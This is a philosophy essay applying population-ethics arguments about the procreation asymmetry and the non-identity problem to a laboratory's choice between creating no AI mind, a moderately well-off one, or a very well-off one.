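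Finally, the two kinds of reason arise differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, promissory obligations are voluntary, we owe them only to those we have promised, and an act of will seems to create them immediately, unlike the obligations we incur by deliberately damaging someone's property. Creating an AI mind seems more like causing damage, because our reasons depend on the result. I can't normally make a promise by accident, but a laboratory could create a mind with welfare while believing it was building an ordinary tool. If that mind's life could go badly, its welfare would matter whatever its makers had intended. Other people could also have reasons to help it, whereas only I can keep my promise.

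These differences make it harder to use our judgments about promises as a guide to creating AI minds, though none of them proves that Frick is wrong about the laboratory's reasons.

### Designing the desires that a life must satisfy

In one respect, AI minds might seem to resemble promises more than children do. I can choose what to promise, and I can make sure I keep my word by promising something easy. Parents have only limited control over what their child will want, but a laboratory might be able to choose a mind's desires in detail. An extreme example is the mind Shulman and Bostrom describe, which only wants someone to press a red button.

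If welfare consists in satisfied desires, engineers can improve a life by giving the mind more of what it wants or by making it want what it will get anyway. Suppose Modest would want long conversations with people, which the laboratory could only sometimes provide. The engineers might instead design a mind that wants only a steady supply of electricity. Almost all of this mind's desires would be satisfied. If its welfare was therefore higher, the Selection Requirement would give the laboratory a reason to build it rather than Modest.

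This resembles promising to bring cookies that you were going to bring anyway, and we may doubt that the new design's satisfied desire is worth much more than your promise. Aaron's examples help explain the doubt, since satisfying a desire for electricity seems more like having someone scratch your nose when you want them to, and satisfying a desire for conversation seems more like learning an instrument you wanted to learn.

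A defender of the analogy could go further and hold that satisfying a desire is never better than not having it. Aaron mentions that Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels have defended roughly this view. Satisfied and frustrated desires would then be much more like kept and broken promises. But on this view even the best life is not good for the one who lives it, so neither Modest nor Rich could have welfare above zero. Frick can't accept that without giving up his account of why Rich is better. Aaron also finds the view unappealing when he considers desires such as wanting to have friends.

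A more moderate response is to count only some desires. Shulman and Bostrom consider theories that exclude unreasonable desires, or that require the individual to endorse a desire or feel joy when it is satisfied. They think designers could probably meet such requirements by making minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, approve of wanting them, and easily get close equivalents in virtual reality. Defining a good life as one that fulfils an individual's nature or purpose may not help, because a creator's intentions might define a digital mind's purpose. A mind made to sort invoices might then flourish by sorting them.

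If I promise someone something trivial, they can complain that it isn't worth having. A laboratory that designs a mind's desires may also determine whether the mind will complain, which makes the mind's inability to refuse more serious. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related case, in which designers shape new minds' preferences so that the minds will support certain rights and privileges for humans. They ask whether it is objectionable to secure consent in this way, and compare it with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions.

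Choosing a digital mind's preferences might be less troubling than engineering a child's for two reasons, though they don't settle the question. A child would develop in some way without its parents' engineering, but a digital mind may have no obvious default, so its programmers have to choose some preferences for it. An engineered child might also have suppressed inclinations that conflict with the intended ones, while designers might be able to make a digital mind more unified.

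These are reasonable points about whether the designers interfere with the mind or cause it inner conflict. But they don't make the mind's consent good evidence that its life is going well, because the designers could have produced the same consent to a much worse arrangement. Frick has a partial answer. His standard is welfare, and a mind's approval of its life doesn't satisfy that standard unless the life is worth living.

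But this answer depends on knowing what welfare is, and Frick takes no position on that. His neutrality is reasonable for ordinary choices about children, where different theories of welfare often give the same ranking of two lives. They may do so much less often for minds whose desires someone has designed. The mind that wants only electricity might be better off according to a theory that counts every satisfied desire, while Modest might be better off according to one that gives weight to friendship or understanding. The Selection Requirement gives the laboratory a reason to create the better-off mind, but the engineers would still have to find out which mind that is.

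## Whether the reason to choose the better-off mind is owed to anyone

Suppose the engineers have established that the Rich mind would be better off, and the laboratory builds the Modest mind anyway. The Selection Requirement implies that the laboratory has gone against a reason. It is harder to say whom the laboratory has let down, because the Modest mind has a good life and could never have had a better one, and the Rich mind doesn't exist.

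### Narrow, wide and impersonal principles

Narrow person-affecting principles give no reason against building Modest, since doing so is neither bad nor worse for any particular individual. On a wide person-affecting principle, such as Parfit's Wide Total Principle, a good life counts as a benefit to the being we create, and we can compare benefits to different beings. The Modest mind would get a benefit of 40 and the Rich mind 90, so the laboratory should build Rich. Impersonal principles such as totalism also favour Rich, but only because that outcome contains more welfare, whoever has it.

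A narrow principle would not favour Rich even if existing with a good life were better for someone than never existing. Each outcome would then be better for the mind that exists in it. To favour Rich, we would have to compare the sizes of the two benefits, as a wide principle does, and we would then also have a reason to build Rich rather than nothing. Comparisons with never existing may not make sense anyway. In a paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, Bykvist discusses the idea that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in at least one of them. He finds it implausible that existing could be worse for a person than not existing, since this seems to imply that she would have been better off if she had never existed. He concludes that we should give up the idea in this form.

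Frick admits that the Selection Requirement is not a narrow principle, and he doubts that any narrow principle could replace it. If having the moderately happy child X were wrong because of what it did to X, it would presumably also be wrong when the only alternative was to have no child, but it doesn't seem wrong then. He also thinks parents do not wrong a child by creating it if its life is worth living and as good as they could have made it. On his view, then, the laboratory can act wrongly in building Modest without wronging anyone.

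### Frick's appeal to what we should want

Frick nevertheless thinks the preference for Rich comes from concern for individuals. If a being exists, we have reason to want its life to go as well as possible. If the laboratory builds Modest, there will be a mind at 40 whose life the laboratory has reason to want to be much better. If it builds Rich, there will be a mind at 90, and the actual world will be closer to the one the laboratory should ideally want. Frick does not assume any reason to want either mind to exist.

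In their paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, Bykvist and Campbell object that this kind of closeness is undefined if welfare has no ceiling, because there is then no best life that a life at 90 could be closer to than a life at 40. Frick could assume a ceiling, but he can't set it at what is practically feasible, because he thinks we should regret a mediocre life even if it could not in practice have gone better. Bykvist and Campbell ask which wider kind of possibility he has in mind, such as technological or psychological possibility. The choice would be especially hard for software minds, because engineers might be able to change their psychological limits.

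But Frick probably doesn't need a ceiling. For any target at 90 or above, a life at 90 is 50 points closer than a life at 40. He needs only the claim that more welfare is better for the one who has it.

It is harder to say what kind of conditional he is using. Bykvist and Campbell consider three readings:

- You have a reason to make it true that, if you create a being, you want its life to go as well as possible.
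- You have a reason to want it to be true that, if you create a being, its life goes as well as possible.
- If you create a being, you have a reason to want its life to go as well as possible.

On the first reading, Rule 2 gives you a reason not to create a being if you unavoidably won't want its life to go well, perhaps because you will be dead when it is alive. So a laboratory whose staff would all die before the Rich mind started running would have a reason not to build it, however good its life would be.

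The second reading is worse. The Rich mind's life won't be the best possible, so a rule like Rule 2 gives the laboratory a reason to want the mind not to exist. Frick recognises no reason on the Rich mind's behalf to want it to exist, so nothing outweighs the reason against. If reasons to want something are also reasons to bring it about, as his defence seems to require, the laboratory should build nothing, even if the Rich mind's life would be splendid throughout.

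The third reading avoids both problems, but we still need to explain how what the laboratory would have reason to want gives it a reason to build Rich. One explanation is that the laboratory would have more reason to regret that the Modest mind's life was not better than to regret the same about the Rich mind's life, and that it should choose the outcome it would have less reason to regret. Bykvist and Campbell find it implausible that we should feel any regret about creating someone with a fantastic, uniformly good life just because it could have been even better. They also point out that the laboratory would have nothing of this kind to regret if it built nothing, which seems to make None the best option.

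Another way is to replace regret with a positive attitude. The laboratory would have reason to favour the Modest mind's situation and more reason to favour the Rich mind's. But it would then seem to have a reason to build either mind rather than nothing. If we assume a ceiling of 100, purely for illustration, we can measure regret by the shortfall from 100 and favour by the welfare itself:

| Option | Reason for regret | Reason for favour |
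|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 60 | 40 |
| Rich | 10 | 90 |

None, the option of building no mind, ranks first by regret and last by favour. Frick needs Rich to rank above Modest, with neither ranked above or below None. He could get this by comparing only the outcomes in which the laboratory builds a mind, but Bykvist and Campbell would ask what justifies leaving None out. Stipulating that reasons for favour never support creating anyone would only restate the procreation asymmetry.

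Frick has a better answer to the objection about regret. After building Rich, the laboratory can wish, for the Rich mind's sake, that its life were even better. This is different from wishing the laboratory had built nothing, because building nothing would have done the Rich mind no good.

If the laboratory wishes, for Modest's sake, that Modest's life were better, it wants an outcome in which Modest exists and is better off. Building Rich instead would not have fulfilled this wish. It would have made "the mind the laboratory builds" better off, but that description refers to a different individual in each outcome. So wanting each being to do well for its own sake does not by itself give us a reason to prefer that a different being exist.

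### Are the two minds interchangeable?

Chappell has a related worry about the Selection Requirement. If the two minds would ground separate standards, he doesn't see why we should choose the one we could satisfy more fully. It would seem more natural to call the standards incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. Frick instead seems to need a further standard requiring us to satisfy such standards as fully as we can, whichever individuals they belong to. Chappell suspects that this treats the standards as too interchangeable. That would be embarrassing for Frick, who criticises totalists for treating individuals as interchangeable containers for welfare.

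A case in Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) suggests a reply. You can save either Dylan or Ester, but not both. Each would go on to have 60 years of happiness, but Dylan would also have six months of suffering, and Ester would have none. Many people think you may save Dylan, or even that you should give each of them an equal chance. Pummer's explanation is that there is a strong reason to save each of them in particular. He thinks there is no comparable reason to create any particular happy person, so we shouldn't expect it to matter in the same way which one we create. The laboratory might therefore have to toss a coin if two running minds needed rescue, but not to decide between the Modest and Rich designs.

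This seems a good reply to the charge of disrespect, since nobody yet exists for the laboratory to treat as replaceable. But the reply depends on the claim that it doesn't matter which individual the laboratory creates, so it can't also show that preferring Rich is a form of concern for a particular individual.

### Pummer's permitting reasons

Pummer prefers to tie all such reasons to particular individuals. He doubts that the two minds' standards are of the same kind in the sense Frick needs, because there would be nothing to say, from any individual's point of view, against creating the less happy of two people whose lives contain nothing bad. Others also explain the procreation asymmetry by the absence of anyone who could complain. Thornley finds this appealing but incomplete, because it doesn't settle what to do when we could create more than one person.

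Pummer fills the gap by distinguishing requiring reasons from permitting reasons. A requiring reason to do something tends to make it wrong not to do it, while a permitting reason tends to make an act permissible without tending to make it required. For example, you have a requiring reason to save a stranger from a falling boulder, but if you would lose your legs doing so, you also have a permitting reason not to. An act is wrong if the requiring reasons favour some alternative overall and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to make up for this.

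Pummer uses "happiness" and "suffering" for whatever is good and bad in a life, and makes four claims:

1. There is a requiring reason not to create a life insofar as it contains suffering.
2. There is no requiring reason to create a life insofar as it contains happiness.
3. There is a permitting reason to create a life insofar as it contains more happiness than the alternative.
4. There is a requiring reason to create someone with more happiness rather than create the same individual with less.

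The first claim applies even to lives that are well worth living, because the person living such a life could still object to being created on account of the suffering in it. But we may create someone who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering if the alternative is to create nobody, because the happiness gives us a strong enough permitting reason.

Permitting reasons also count in favour of an act. So Pummer, unlike Frick, thinks the Rich mind's happiness would be a reason to build it. But it would be only a permitting reason, not a requiring one, and he thinks we can ignore merely permitting reasons without even being unkind or irrational. Building Rich would then be optional, even though there is a reason to do it and it burdens nobody.

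In Pummer's main example, Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, while Bobby would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. We may create Amy if the only alternative is to create nobody, because her happiness makes up for her suffering. If we could create Bobby instead, her suffering still counts against creating her, but her happiness no longer makes up for it, because she wouldn't be any happier than he would. Pummer shows how Frick could be wrong to assume that an objection made on X's behalf to creating X would also apply when the alternative was no child.

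Pummer writes about people. To apply his view to the laboratory, we need to know how much happiness and suffering make up each mind's total of 40 or 90. Here are four possibilities:

| Modest | Rich | What the laboratory may build, if it builds one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90 happiness, 50 suffering | 90 happiness, 0 suffering | Only Rich |
| 50 happiness, 10 suffering | 100 happiness, 10 suffering | Only Rich |
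| 40 happiness, 0 suffering | 90 happiness, 0 suffering | Either |
| 40 happiness, 0 suffering | 110 happiness, 20 suffering | Either, if the extra happiness justifies the suffering |

The first row is like the choice between Amy and Bobby. In the second, the two minds would suffer equally, so Pummer needs another principle. He proposes that when a being's happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it rather than choose some alternative, it also wholly or partly silences the requiring reason that its suffering gives us to choose that alternative. Rich's extra 50 units of happiness weaken the reason its suffering gives us to build Modest instead. Modest has no extra happiness to weaken the reason its suffering gives us to build Rich, so the requiring reasons favour Rich overall.

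Pummer supports this principle with a separate case. Suppose you can press a button that saves Fred from a broken toe and also creates someone who will have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. He thinks you should press it. But six months of suffering is much worse than a broken toe, so without silencing, the requiring reasons would weigh against pressing it.

In the third row, neither life contains any suffering, and Pummer accepts that the laboratory may build either mind. He suspects that people who disagree haven't really imagined a life without suffering. To imagine one, we have to picture someone who comes into existence as an adult on a distant planet, enjoys food, natural beauty and mathematics, and is never even mildly bored. He thinks most people drawn to the asymmetry will then no longer think it wrong to create the less happy person.

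Such lives are little more than a thought experiment for human children, but designers of digital minds might realistically be able to create them, if Shulman and Bostrom are right about how freely designers could reshape a mind's capacity for enjoyment. On Pummer's view, a laboratory that could build minds that never suffer would have no requiring reason to make a new mind with a welfare of 90 rather than a different one with a welfare of 40. Many people who prefer Rich will find this hard to accept.

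The principle about silencing also makes the strength of the reason depend on the wrong thing. Suppose the engineers add a minute of mild discomfort to each life in the third row. By Pummer's principle, the laboratory must now build Rich if it builds either. But the only requiring reason for Rich comes from the Modest mind's minute of discomfort, so it can't be stronger than a reason to prevent that minute. A trivial extra cost could outweigh it, even though the Rich mind would be better off by 50. Pummer leaves open exactly how silencing works, so he may be able to revise this, but it is hard to see how he could make the reason's strength match the size of the gap without letting happiness give a requiring reason.

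Pummer thinks that in the first two rows, the Modest mind would have a complaint about its suffering, though not about its life as a whole. He leaves open whether this complaint is enough for building Modest to wrong the mind. If it isn't, he says, we should give up the idea that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.

### Aaron's appeal to unfulfilled potential

Frick's critic Aaron has since developed a theory that also covers lives without suffering. In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, Aaron (2023) argues that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good. One bad thing is the misfortune of unfulfilled potential, the extent to which a life falls short of what it could have been. Suppose we can create someone who will die at 30 after a happy life, or someone else who will live happily to 70. Even if neither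 suffers, the person who dies at 30 fulfils much less of the human potential for a good life. That gives us a reason not to create that person when we could create the other.

Aaron measures a being's potential by what members of its kind can achieve, even if that being could never have achieved it. Otherwise, a boy born with an incurable condition that limits him to the welfare of a contented dog would be no more unfortunate than the dog. On this measure, someone can also be unfortunate even if they could not have existed with a better life, as the preference for Rich requires.

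He doesn't need a ceiling on welfare either. Missing out on a higher level is a greater misfortune the more likely members of the kind were to reach it, so the remotest levels hardly count. Aaron compares this with the area under a curve that keeps falling towards zero, which can be finite even though the curve never ends. We can write the misfortune of a life at level *w* as

*M*(*w*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *w* upwards without limit,

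where *p*(*x*) is the probability that a member of the kind reaches at least level *x*. Aaron doesn't specify a curve, but suppose that *p*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/100) for both designs. The Modest mind's misfortune is then about 67 and the Rich mind's about 41, so there is more reason against building Modest. Frick could use the same method to make sense of closeness without a ceiling.

The Rich mind also has unfulfilled potential, which seems to count against building it at all. Aaron replies that good things can justify bad ones without giving us a reason to create anything. He compares this to a lamppost, which can stop a dog from running away without pulling in the other direction. The Rich mind's happiness can justify its misfortune when the alternative is to build nothing. But creating a life is unjustified, all else being equal, if we could instead create one with at least as much good and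 less bad. If neither mind would suffer, this rules out Modest when Rich is available.

Aaron finds some support in cases involving animals. Suppose we could create either a thousand crabs or a thousand humans, each of which would live for about four years and experience only mild bodily pleasure. There seems to be a reason not to create the humans, even though the total pleasure is equal. And if we could create either a flourishing human or a flourishing cat, he thinks there is no reason to choose the human. On this he disagrees with Frick, who uses an absolute measure of welfare and so favours whichever life has more.

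Machines are a harder test because they have no obvious equivalent of a species, which was also a problem for McMahan's notion of fortune. Suppose Modest belongs to a simple kind with *p*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/20), whose members rarely get far above 40, while Rich belongs to a more capable kind with *p*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/200). The Modest mind's misfortune would be less than 3 and the Rich mind's more than 127, so the preference for Rich would disappear. A laboratory might also influence the probabilities. If it built only mediocre minds of some kind, high welfare would become rare for that kind, and mediocrity might no longer count as much of a misfortune. Aaron says his approach seems to work well for known, actual kinds. For merely possible ones, he considers adding some idea of what is fitting for a being, such as its dignity or purpose. But a designer might be able to choose a purpose that is easy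 to fulfil, as with other accounts based on purpose.

Pummer has a different objection to theories like Aaron's. Suppose that opening your fridge to get some watermelon would cause someone far away to exist for one moderately happy day, with no sadness or boredom, and then die peacefully. This life would fall far short of what a human life can be. If the shortfall is a serious reason against creating it, one day's happiness may not be enough to justify creating it, and in that case opening the fridge would be wrong. Pummer thinks opening the fridge would be permissible.

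Software instances can easily have very short lives, so his example is less contrived than it sounds. If an instance enjoyed one pleasant minute while others of its kind commonly ran for years, its unfulfilled potential would be enormous. The laboratory could say that short-lived instances are a separate kind, but it could then make the misfortune disappear just by choosing a narrower category.

### How impersonal is the preference for Rich?

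Frick denies that his view is impersonal, because on his account our reasons to give people good lives are bearer-regarding. That explains why welfare matters, but it doesn't show that the reason to build Rich rather than Modest depends on who would have the welfare. The reason seems not to depend on this. If the engineers replaced Rich with a design that would give a third individual a life at 90, the reason to build it rather than Modest would be just as strong. By contrast, if I have promised Ann a lift, giving Ben a better one doesn't keep my promise.

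In this sense, the preference is impersonal. When the laboratory will build exactly one mind, the Selection Requirement ranks designs with lives worth living in the same order as totalism does. This ranking also agrees with Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim, that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people are worse off is worse. Frick differs from totalists mainly in not extending the comparison to None.

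That is consistent, and he openly says that the Selection Requirement is not a narrow principle. But he presents the preference for Rich as a consequence of wanting each being's life to go well for its own sake, and it doesn't follow from that alone. He also has to believe that it is better if the mind we create is well off, whichever mind it is. Someone can believe this without being a totalist, but it is a belief about which outcomes to prefer, and it can be true even if no particular mind benefits.

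Pummer and Aaron appeal to something bad in the Modest mind's own life, its suffering or its unfulfilled potential, so they come closer to giving the laboratory a reason that concerns a particular individual. But in both theories, whether this makes it wrong to build Modest depends on how another mind would have fared, even though that mind's existence would not have benefited the Modest mind. If the Modest mind never suffered and later learned about the Rich design, it could agree with an outside critic that the laboratory had chosen poorly, but on Frick's view it would have no complaint of its own.

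## Choosing among no mind, a well-off mind and a worse-off mind

A laboratory that could have built Rich chooses poorly if it builds Modest. It doesn't choose poorly if it builds nothing, or if it builds Modest when no better design is available. Anyone who holds both judgments about creating AI minds will therefore want these verdicts:

| Available options | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| None, Modest | Both |
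| None, Rich | Both |
| Modest, Rich | Only Rich |
| None, Modest, Rich | None and Rich |

The last row looks odd because Modest is permissible when the only other option is None, but wrong when Rich is also available, even though the laboratory doesn't have to build Rich.

Frick accepts this pattern for children. He thinks that someone who could have no child, a moderately happy child or a very happy one is open to "justified criticism" for having the moderately happy child, but not for having no child. Thornley discusses a similar case in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, in which we can create nobody, Amy with a welfare of 1, or Amy with a welfare of 100. The philosopher Joe Horton also thinks we may create nobody but may not create Amy at 1. His verdict is easier to accept than the one about Modest, because creating Amy at 1 is worse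 for her than creating her at 100.

### From contrastive reasons to wrongness

The Selection Requirement does not by itself imply that building Modest is wrong, because it gives only a pro tanto reason, and people often act permissibly against such reasons. We need a principle that connects reasons with wrongness, and a simple one would be:

- An option is wrong if the agent has a contrastive moral reason to choose some available alternative instead, and nothing outweighs that reason or justifies going against it. Otherwise the option is permissible.

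This bridge principle gives us all four rows of the table. Everything except welfare is equal in the running example, so nothing outweighs the reason to build Rich rather than Modest. There is no reason to prefer either design to None, or None to either design.

The laboratory might object that the Selection Requirement applies only if it is going to create a new individual, and that it was free not to. But if it builds Modest, it does create one, so the requirement applies. Even if the laboratory builds nothing, we can still say that building Modest would have been wrong, because we are asking which reasons would count against that option if the laboratory took it. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on which option the laboratory chooses, whereas under moral actualism it does.

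The bridge is strict, because it makes it wrong to create a life at 89 if one at 90 is available. We could soften it by saying that only reasons above a certain strength make an act wrong. This wouldn't necessarily help if the engineers could improve every design at no cost. Suppose again that the reason to choose a life at *W* over one at *V* has a strength of √*W* − √*V*, and that a reason needs a strength of 1 to make an act wrong. A design at 110 then makes it wrong to build one at 90, a design at 132 makes it wrong to build one at 110, and so on. It would be wrong to build any design, so the laboratory's only permissible option would be to build nothing. We could avoid this only if the possible gains in strength had a limit, so that above some level of welfare no improvement gave a strong enough reason to make an act wrong.

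### Two conditions on consistent choice

We can check whether the verdicts are consistent using two conditions formulated by the economist Amartya Sen. Contraction consistency requires that an option permissible in a larger set remain permissible when we remove other options. The table meets this condition, since None and Rich are permissible when all three options are available and each remains permissible in every pair that includes it. The bridge guarantees this as long as the reasons for preferring one option to another don't depend on what else is available. An option is wrong only if there is an undefeated reason to choose some alternative instead, and removing alternatives can't create such a reason.

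The other condition is a form of expansion consistency. As Pummer (2019) states it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, if two options are both permissible when they are the only ones, then adding a third must leave either both or neither permissible. The table violates this condition because None and Modest are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding Rich leaves None permissible and not Modest.

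That would be a serious problem if None and Modest were equally choiceworthy, since anything better than one would then be better than the other. But two options can both be permissible without being equal. Suppose you can't say whether a week in the mountains would be better than a week in Rome, and either would be a reasonable choice. The hotel in Rome then offers you a better room at the same price. It would be silly to take the old room, but the mountains are still a reasonable choice, because the better room improves the week in Rome without making it better than the week in the mountains.

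The option None can be incomparable with both designs in the same way. Suppose Rich is more choiceworthy than Modest, and None is not more, less or equally choiceworthy compared with either. Suppose also that an option is permissible if no available option is more choiceworthy. These assumptions yield every row of the table. They also resolve the contradiction between the two judgments, which arises only if None is exactly as choiceworthy as each design.

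Frick calls rational indifference between options fragile if improving one of them would end it, and robust if it wouldn't. On his view, our indifference between creating nobody and creating someone happy is robust, because we would still have no reason to create that person even if their life would be better.

### Saving nobody, one child or two

The same pattern appears in a rescue case of Horton's, which Pummer discusses. Two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one child seems wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. But suppose you dislike one of the children and won't save both. If we ought to choose a permissible option rather than a wrong one, you should let both children die instead of saving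 one. Horton calls this the all or nothing problem, and thinks the best moral view surely would not discourage you from saving the one child.

His solution is that if you are willing to sacrifice your arms to save one child, you can't use the sacrifice as an excuse for not saving both. Doing nothing is then wrong, and if you aren't going to save both, you should save one. Pummer points out that this solution implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever does more than duty requires. The solution also seems to require less of less generous people. If two people keep their arms, but only one was willing to give them up, only the willing one acts wrongly.

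Pummer instead rejects the principle that leads from the two plausible verdicts to the implausible one. In his clearest example, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You may refuse to press either, and it would be wrong to press the first when you could press the second. Yet it would be absurd to say that you ought to let the hundred children die if you aren't going to save the foot. Pummer thinks you have a conditional permission to do the next best thing or nothing if you aren't going to do the best thing.

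The corresponding advice to the laboratory, that it ought to build nothing if it isn't going to build Rich, is much less troubling. In the rescue case, there is a strong reason to save even one child, and only the size of the sacrifice makes it permissible to do nothing. Someone who follows the bad advice lets a child die whom they would otherwise have saved. If the laboratory builds nothing instead of Modest, it leaves nobody in danger and makes nobody worse off. On the conditional view, there was also no reason to build Modest rather than nothing.

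A closer comparison is Pummer's version with six children, in which you can sacrifice your arms to save one child or to save the other five. Saving the one is the worse option, but it is better for that child, who will die if you save the five. Pummer thinks saving the one is wrong, though he admits that this is less obvious here. Like that child, the Modest mind benefits only from the worse option, since it has a good life only if the laboratory chooses that option. But if the laboratory chooses another option, no Modest mind exists to lose anything.

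The conditional view doesn't have to give the laboratory this advice anyway. On Pummer's account, once you have ruled out an option, you may choose the morally best of those that remain, or any that was permissible all along. If the laboratory rules out Rich, it may still choose None, which was permissible all along. There is no reason to prefer None to Modest, so it seems natural to extend the account to allow either.

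Pummer notes that a wide-scope reading can't express the difference between the bad advice and the original verdicts. On that reading, "if you do not save both, you ought to save neither" means only that you ought to save both or neither. Suppose the laboratory has a wide-scope reason to make it true that, if it doesn't build Rich, it builds nothing. If a fire then destroys the Rich design, Rule 1 seems to give the laboratory an unconditional reason to build nothing, although Modest should now be permissible. A defender of wide-scope reasons must reply that the reason against Modest depended on Rich being available, so it no longer applies.

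### The Parent Trap

Suppose that building Rich requires a sacrifice from the laboratory, while building Modest does not. A large enough sacrifice could justify building Modest instead. If the sacrifice is too small to justify that, the laboratory should still be free to build nothing. Some theories designed to support the procreation asymmetry don't allow this, as Campbell and Kaczmarek show with a case about a woman named Wilma.

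Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She would find having a child fulfilling even so. She could take a cure before conceiving, and her child, Pebbles, would then be happy, but the cure would have severe financial and physical costs for Wilma. Their levels of welfare would be:

| Wilma's choice | Wilma | Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | Does not exist |
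| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

Campbell and Kaczmarek think any theory that respects the asymmetry should imply that, if it is wrong for Wilma to have Pebbles without the cure, she may remain childless. Otherwise, her only permissible option would be to create a happy child even though doing so leaves her worse off by 8.

Moral actualism has this result. If Wilma remains childless, she is the only actual person the choice affects, and she would have been better off with a miserable child, so she acts wrongly. If she has Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles counts too, and their total welfare is 11 when it would have been 12 with the cure, so she again acts wrongly. She can avoid wrongdoing only by taking the cure and having Pebbles.

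A theory by the philosopher Caspar Hare, on which an act is permissible if it is best for those who would exist if the agent did it, has the same problem. Spencer suggests two ways to complete his stable actualism, and neither avoids the problem. On the first, every option is wrong when none is best both for actual people and for those who would exist if the agent chose it. Remaining childless is then wrong, along with everything else Wilma could have done. On the second, she must minimise regret, which is how much better she could have done for those who exist given her choice. Remaining childless has a regret of 2, having Pebbles without the cure has a regret of 1, and taking the cure has none.

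The same problem arises even if Pebbles isn't miserable. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a couple in a poor country who would be better off raising a child than remaining childless. They could also send the child to relatives in a rich country. The child would gain more from this than the couple would lose, but the couple would be no better off than if they had remained childless. On the theories above, the couple can avoid acting wrongly only by having a child and sending it away.

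One might reply that Wilma can remain childless because morality allows her to give extra weight to her own welfare. But Campbell and Kaczmarek find the verdict just as implausible if someone else makes the choice and Wilma still bears the burden.

They also try two new versions of stable actualism. One permits every option when no option is stably best. The other counts an option as defeated if some alternative would be better for those who would exist if the agent chose that option. When no option is stably best, it permits only options defeated by alternatives that are themselves defeated. Wilma may then remain childless. Having a miserable child would be better for her, which defeats remaining childless, but taking the cure defeats having a miserable child. Yet both versions also permit her to create someone with a hellish life for a tiny benefit to herself when the only alternative is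 to remain childless.

### Whether conditional reasons escape the trap

Campbell and Kaczmarek mention bearer-regarding theories, including Frick's, among the alternatives that at least capture the asymmetry. Frick's wide-scope reasons seem to let Wilma remain childless. The Threshold Requirement counts against having Pebbles without the cure, whatever Wilma does. She can comply by remaining childless or by taking the cure, and Pebbles's happiness gives her no reason to prefer the cure to childlessness.

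The only possible reason against Wilma remaining childless is that she would gain 2 units of welfare by having a miserable child, and we aren't usually required to benefit ourselves. If someone else is choosing for Wilma, though, her gain of 2 is a moral reason, and Frick has to say that the reason against creating a life at −1 is stronger. He holds that reasons against creating miserable lives are strong, but here a unit of misery would have to count for more than twice as much as a unit of benefit to an existing person.

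He can't give this answer when every possible life is good. Suppose the laboratory's decision affects a patient who already exists. Modest would help to look after her, while Rich would use resources that she needs:

| Option | Patient | New mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Does not exist |
| Modest | 12 | 40 |
| Rich | 2 | 90 |

For simplicity, suppose that the reason to create a mind at 90 rather than a different mind at 40 is as strong as a reason to give an existing individual 50 units of welfare. The laboratory then has more reason to build Modest than nothing, because the patient gains 2 and the Modest mind's good life doesn't count against building it. It has more reason to build Rich than Modest, because the new mind would be better off by 50 and the patient worse off by only 10. And it has more reason to build nothing than Rich, because Rich would leave the patient worse off by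 8 and the Rich mind's good life isn't a reason to build it.

Our reasons now form a cycle, so by the bridge principle all three options are wrong. Moral actualism avoids this particular cycle, but only because it implies that building Modest instead of Rich is not wrong.

We could try applying the bridge in two stages. The laboratory would first compare the designs with one another and rule out Modest because Rich is better. It would then compare Rich with None and choose None for the patient's sake. This fits the conditional wording of the Selection Requirement. The verdict also seems sensible, because it would be strange to require the laboratory to harm the patient to create a happy mind.

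But the verdict violates contraction consistency. None is permissible when all three options are available, but it would be wrong if Modest were the only alternative, since the laboratory would then be denying the patient 2 units of welfare for no reason. Other versions of the bridge can't avoid this, because each option in a circle of three loses to another that the laboratory would have to choose if only those two were available. So whichever option we permit out of the three will be wrong in one of the pairs.

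Campbell and Kaczmarek discuss a practical form of this problem. Suppose Wilma must first destroy the cure in order to remain childless. Some theories imply that she may remain childless while the cure exists, but that once it is gone she must have a miserable child, because this would be better overall. She then has a permissible option that she can't permissibly carry out. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply that defenders of the asymmetry should either deny that this is incoherent or reject one of the verdicts that lead to it. Frick can deny that Wilma is ever required to have a miserable child. In the patient's case, he would have to deny that the laboratory should build Modest when that would help the patient and harm nobody, which seems much harder.

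### Improvable and impairable lives

Some theories avoid the Parent Trap by basing the asymmetry on the idea that people we never create can't complain. According to Thornley, two recent theories of this kind have serious problems in cases with three options.

On Horton's theory, we should act in a way to which nobody can reasonably object. Roughly, someone can reasonably object to an act if another act would have been better for them and for the relevant people in total, and nobody could reasonably object to that other act. Thornley points out that on its most natural reading the theory would even permit us to create any number of miserable people. Horton has since clarified it to avoid this, but Thornley thinks it still fails in the following case:

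| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Does not exist |
| B | 49 | 49 |
| C | Does not exist | 100 |

Bobby can reasonably object to B, because C would have been much better for him. Amy can't reasonably object to A, because only B would have been better for her, and Bobby could reasonably object to B. So A and C are permissible and B is wrong. But if we may choose A, which creates Amy with a life barely worth living, it seems we may also choose B, which gives her a much better life and creates Bobby with one just as good. Thornley calls this the problem of improvable-life avoidance.

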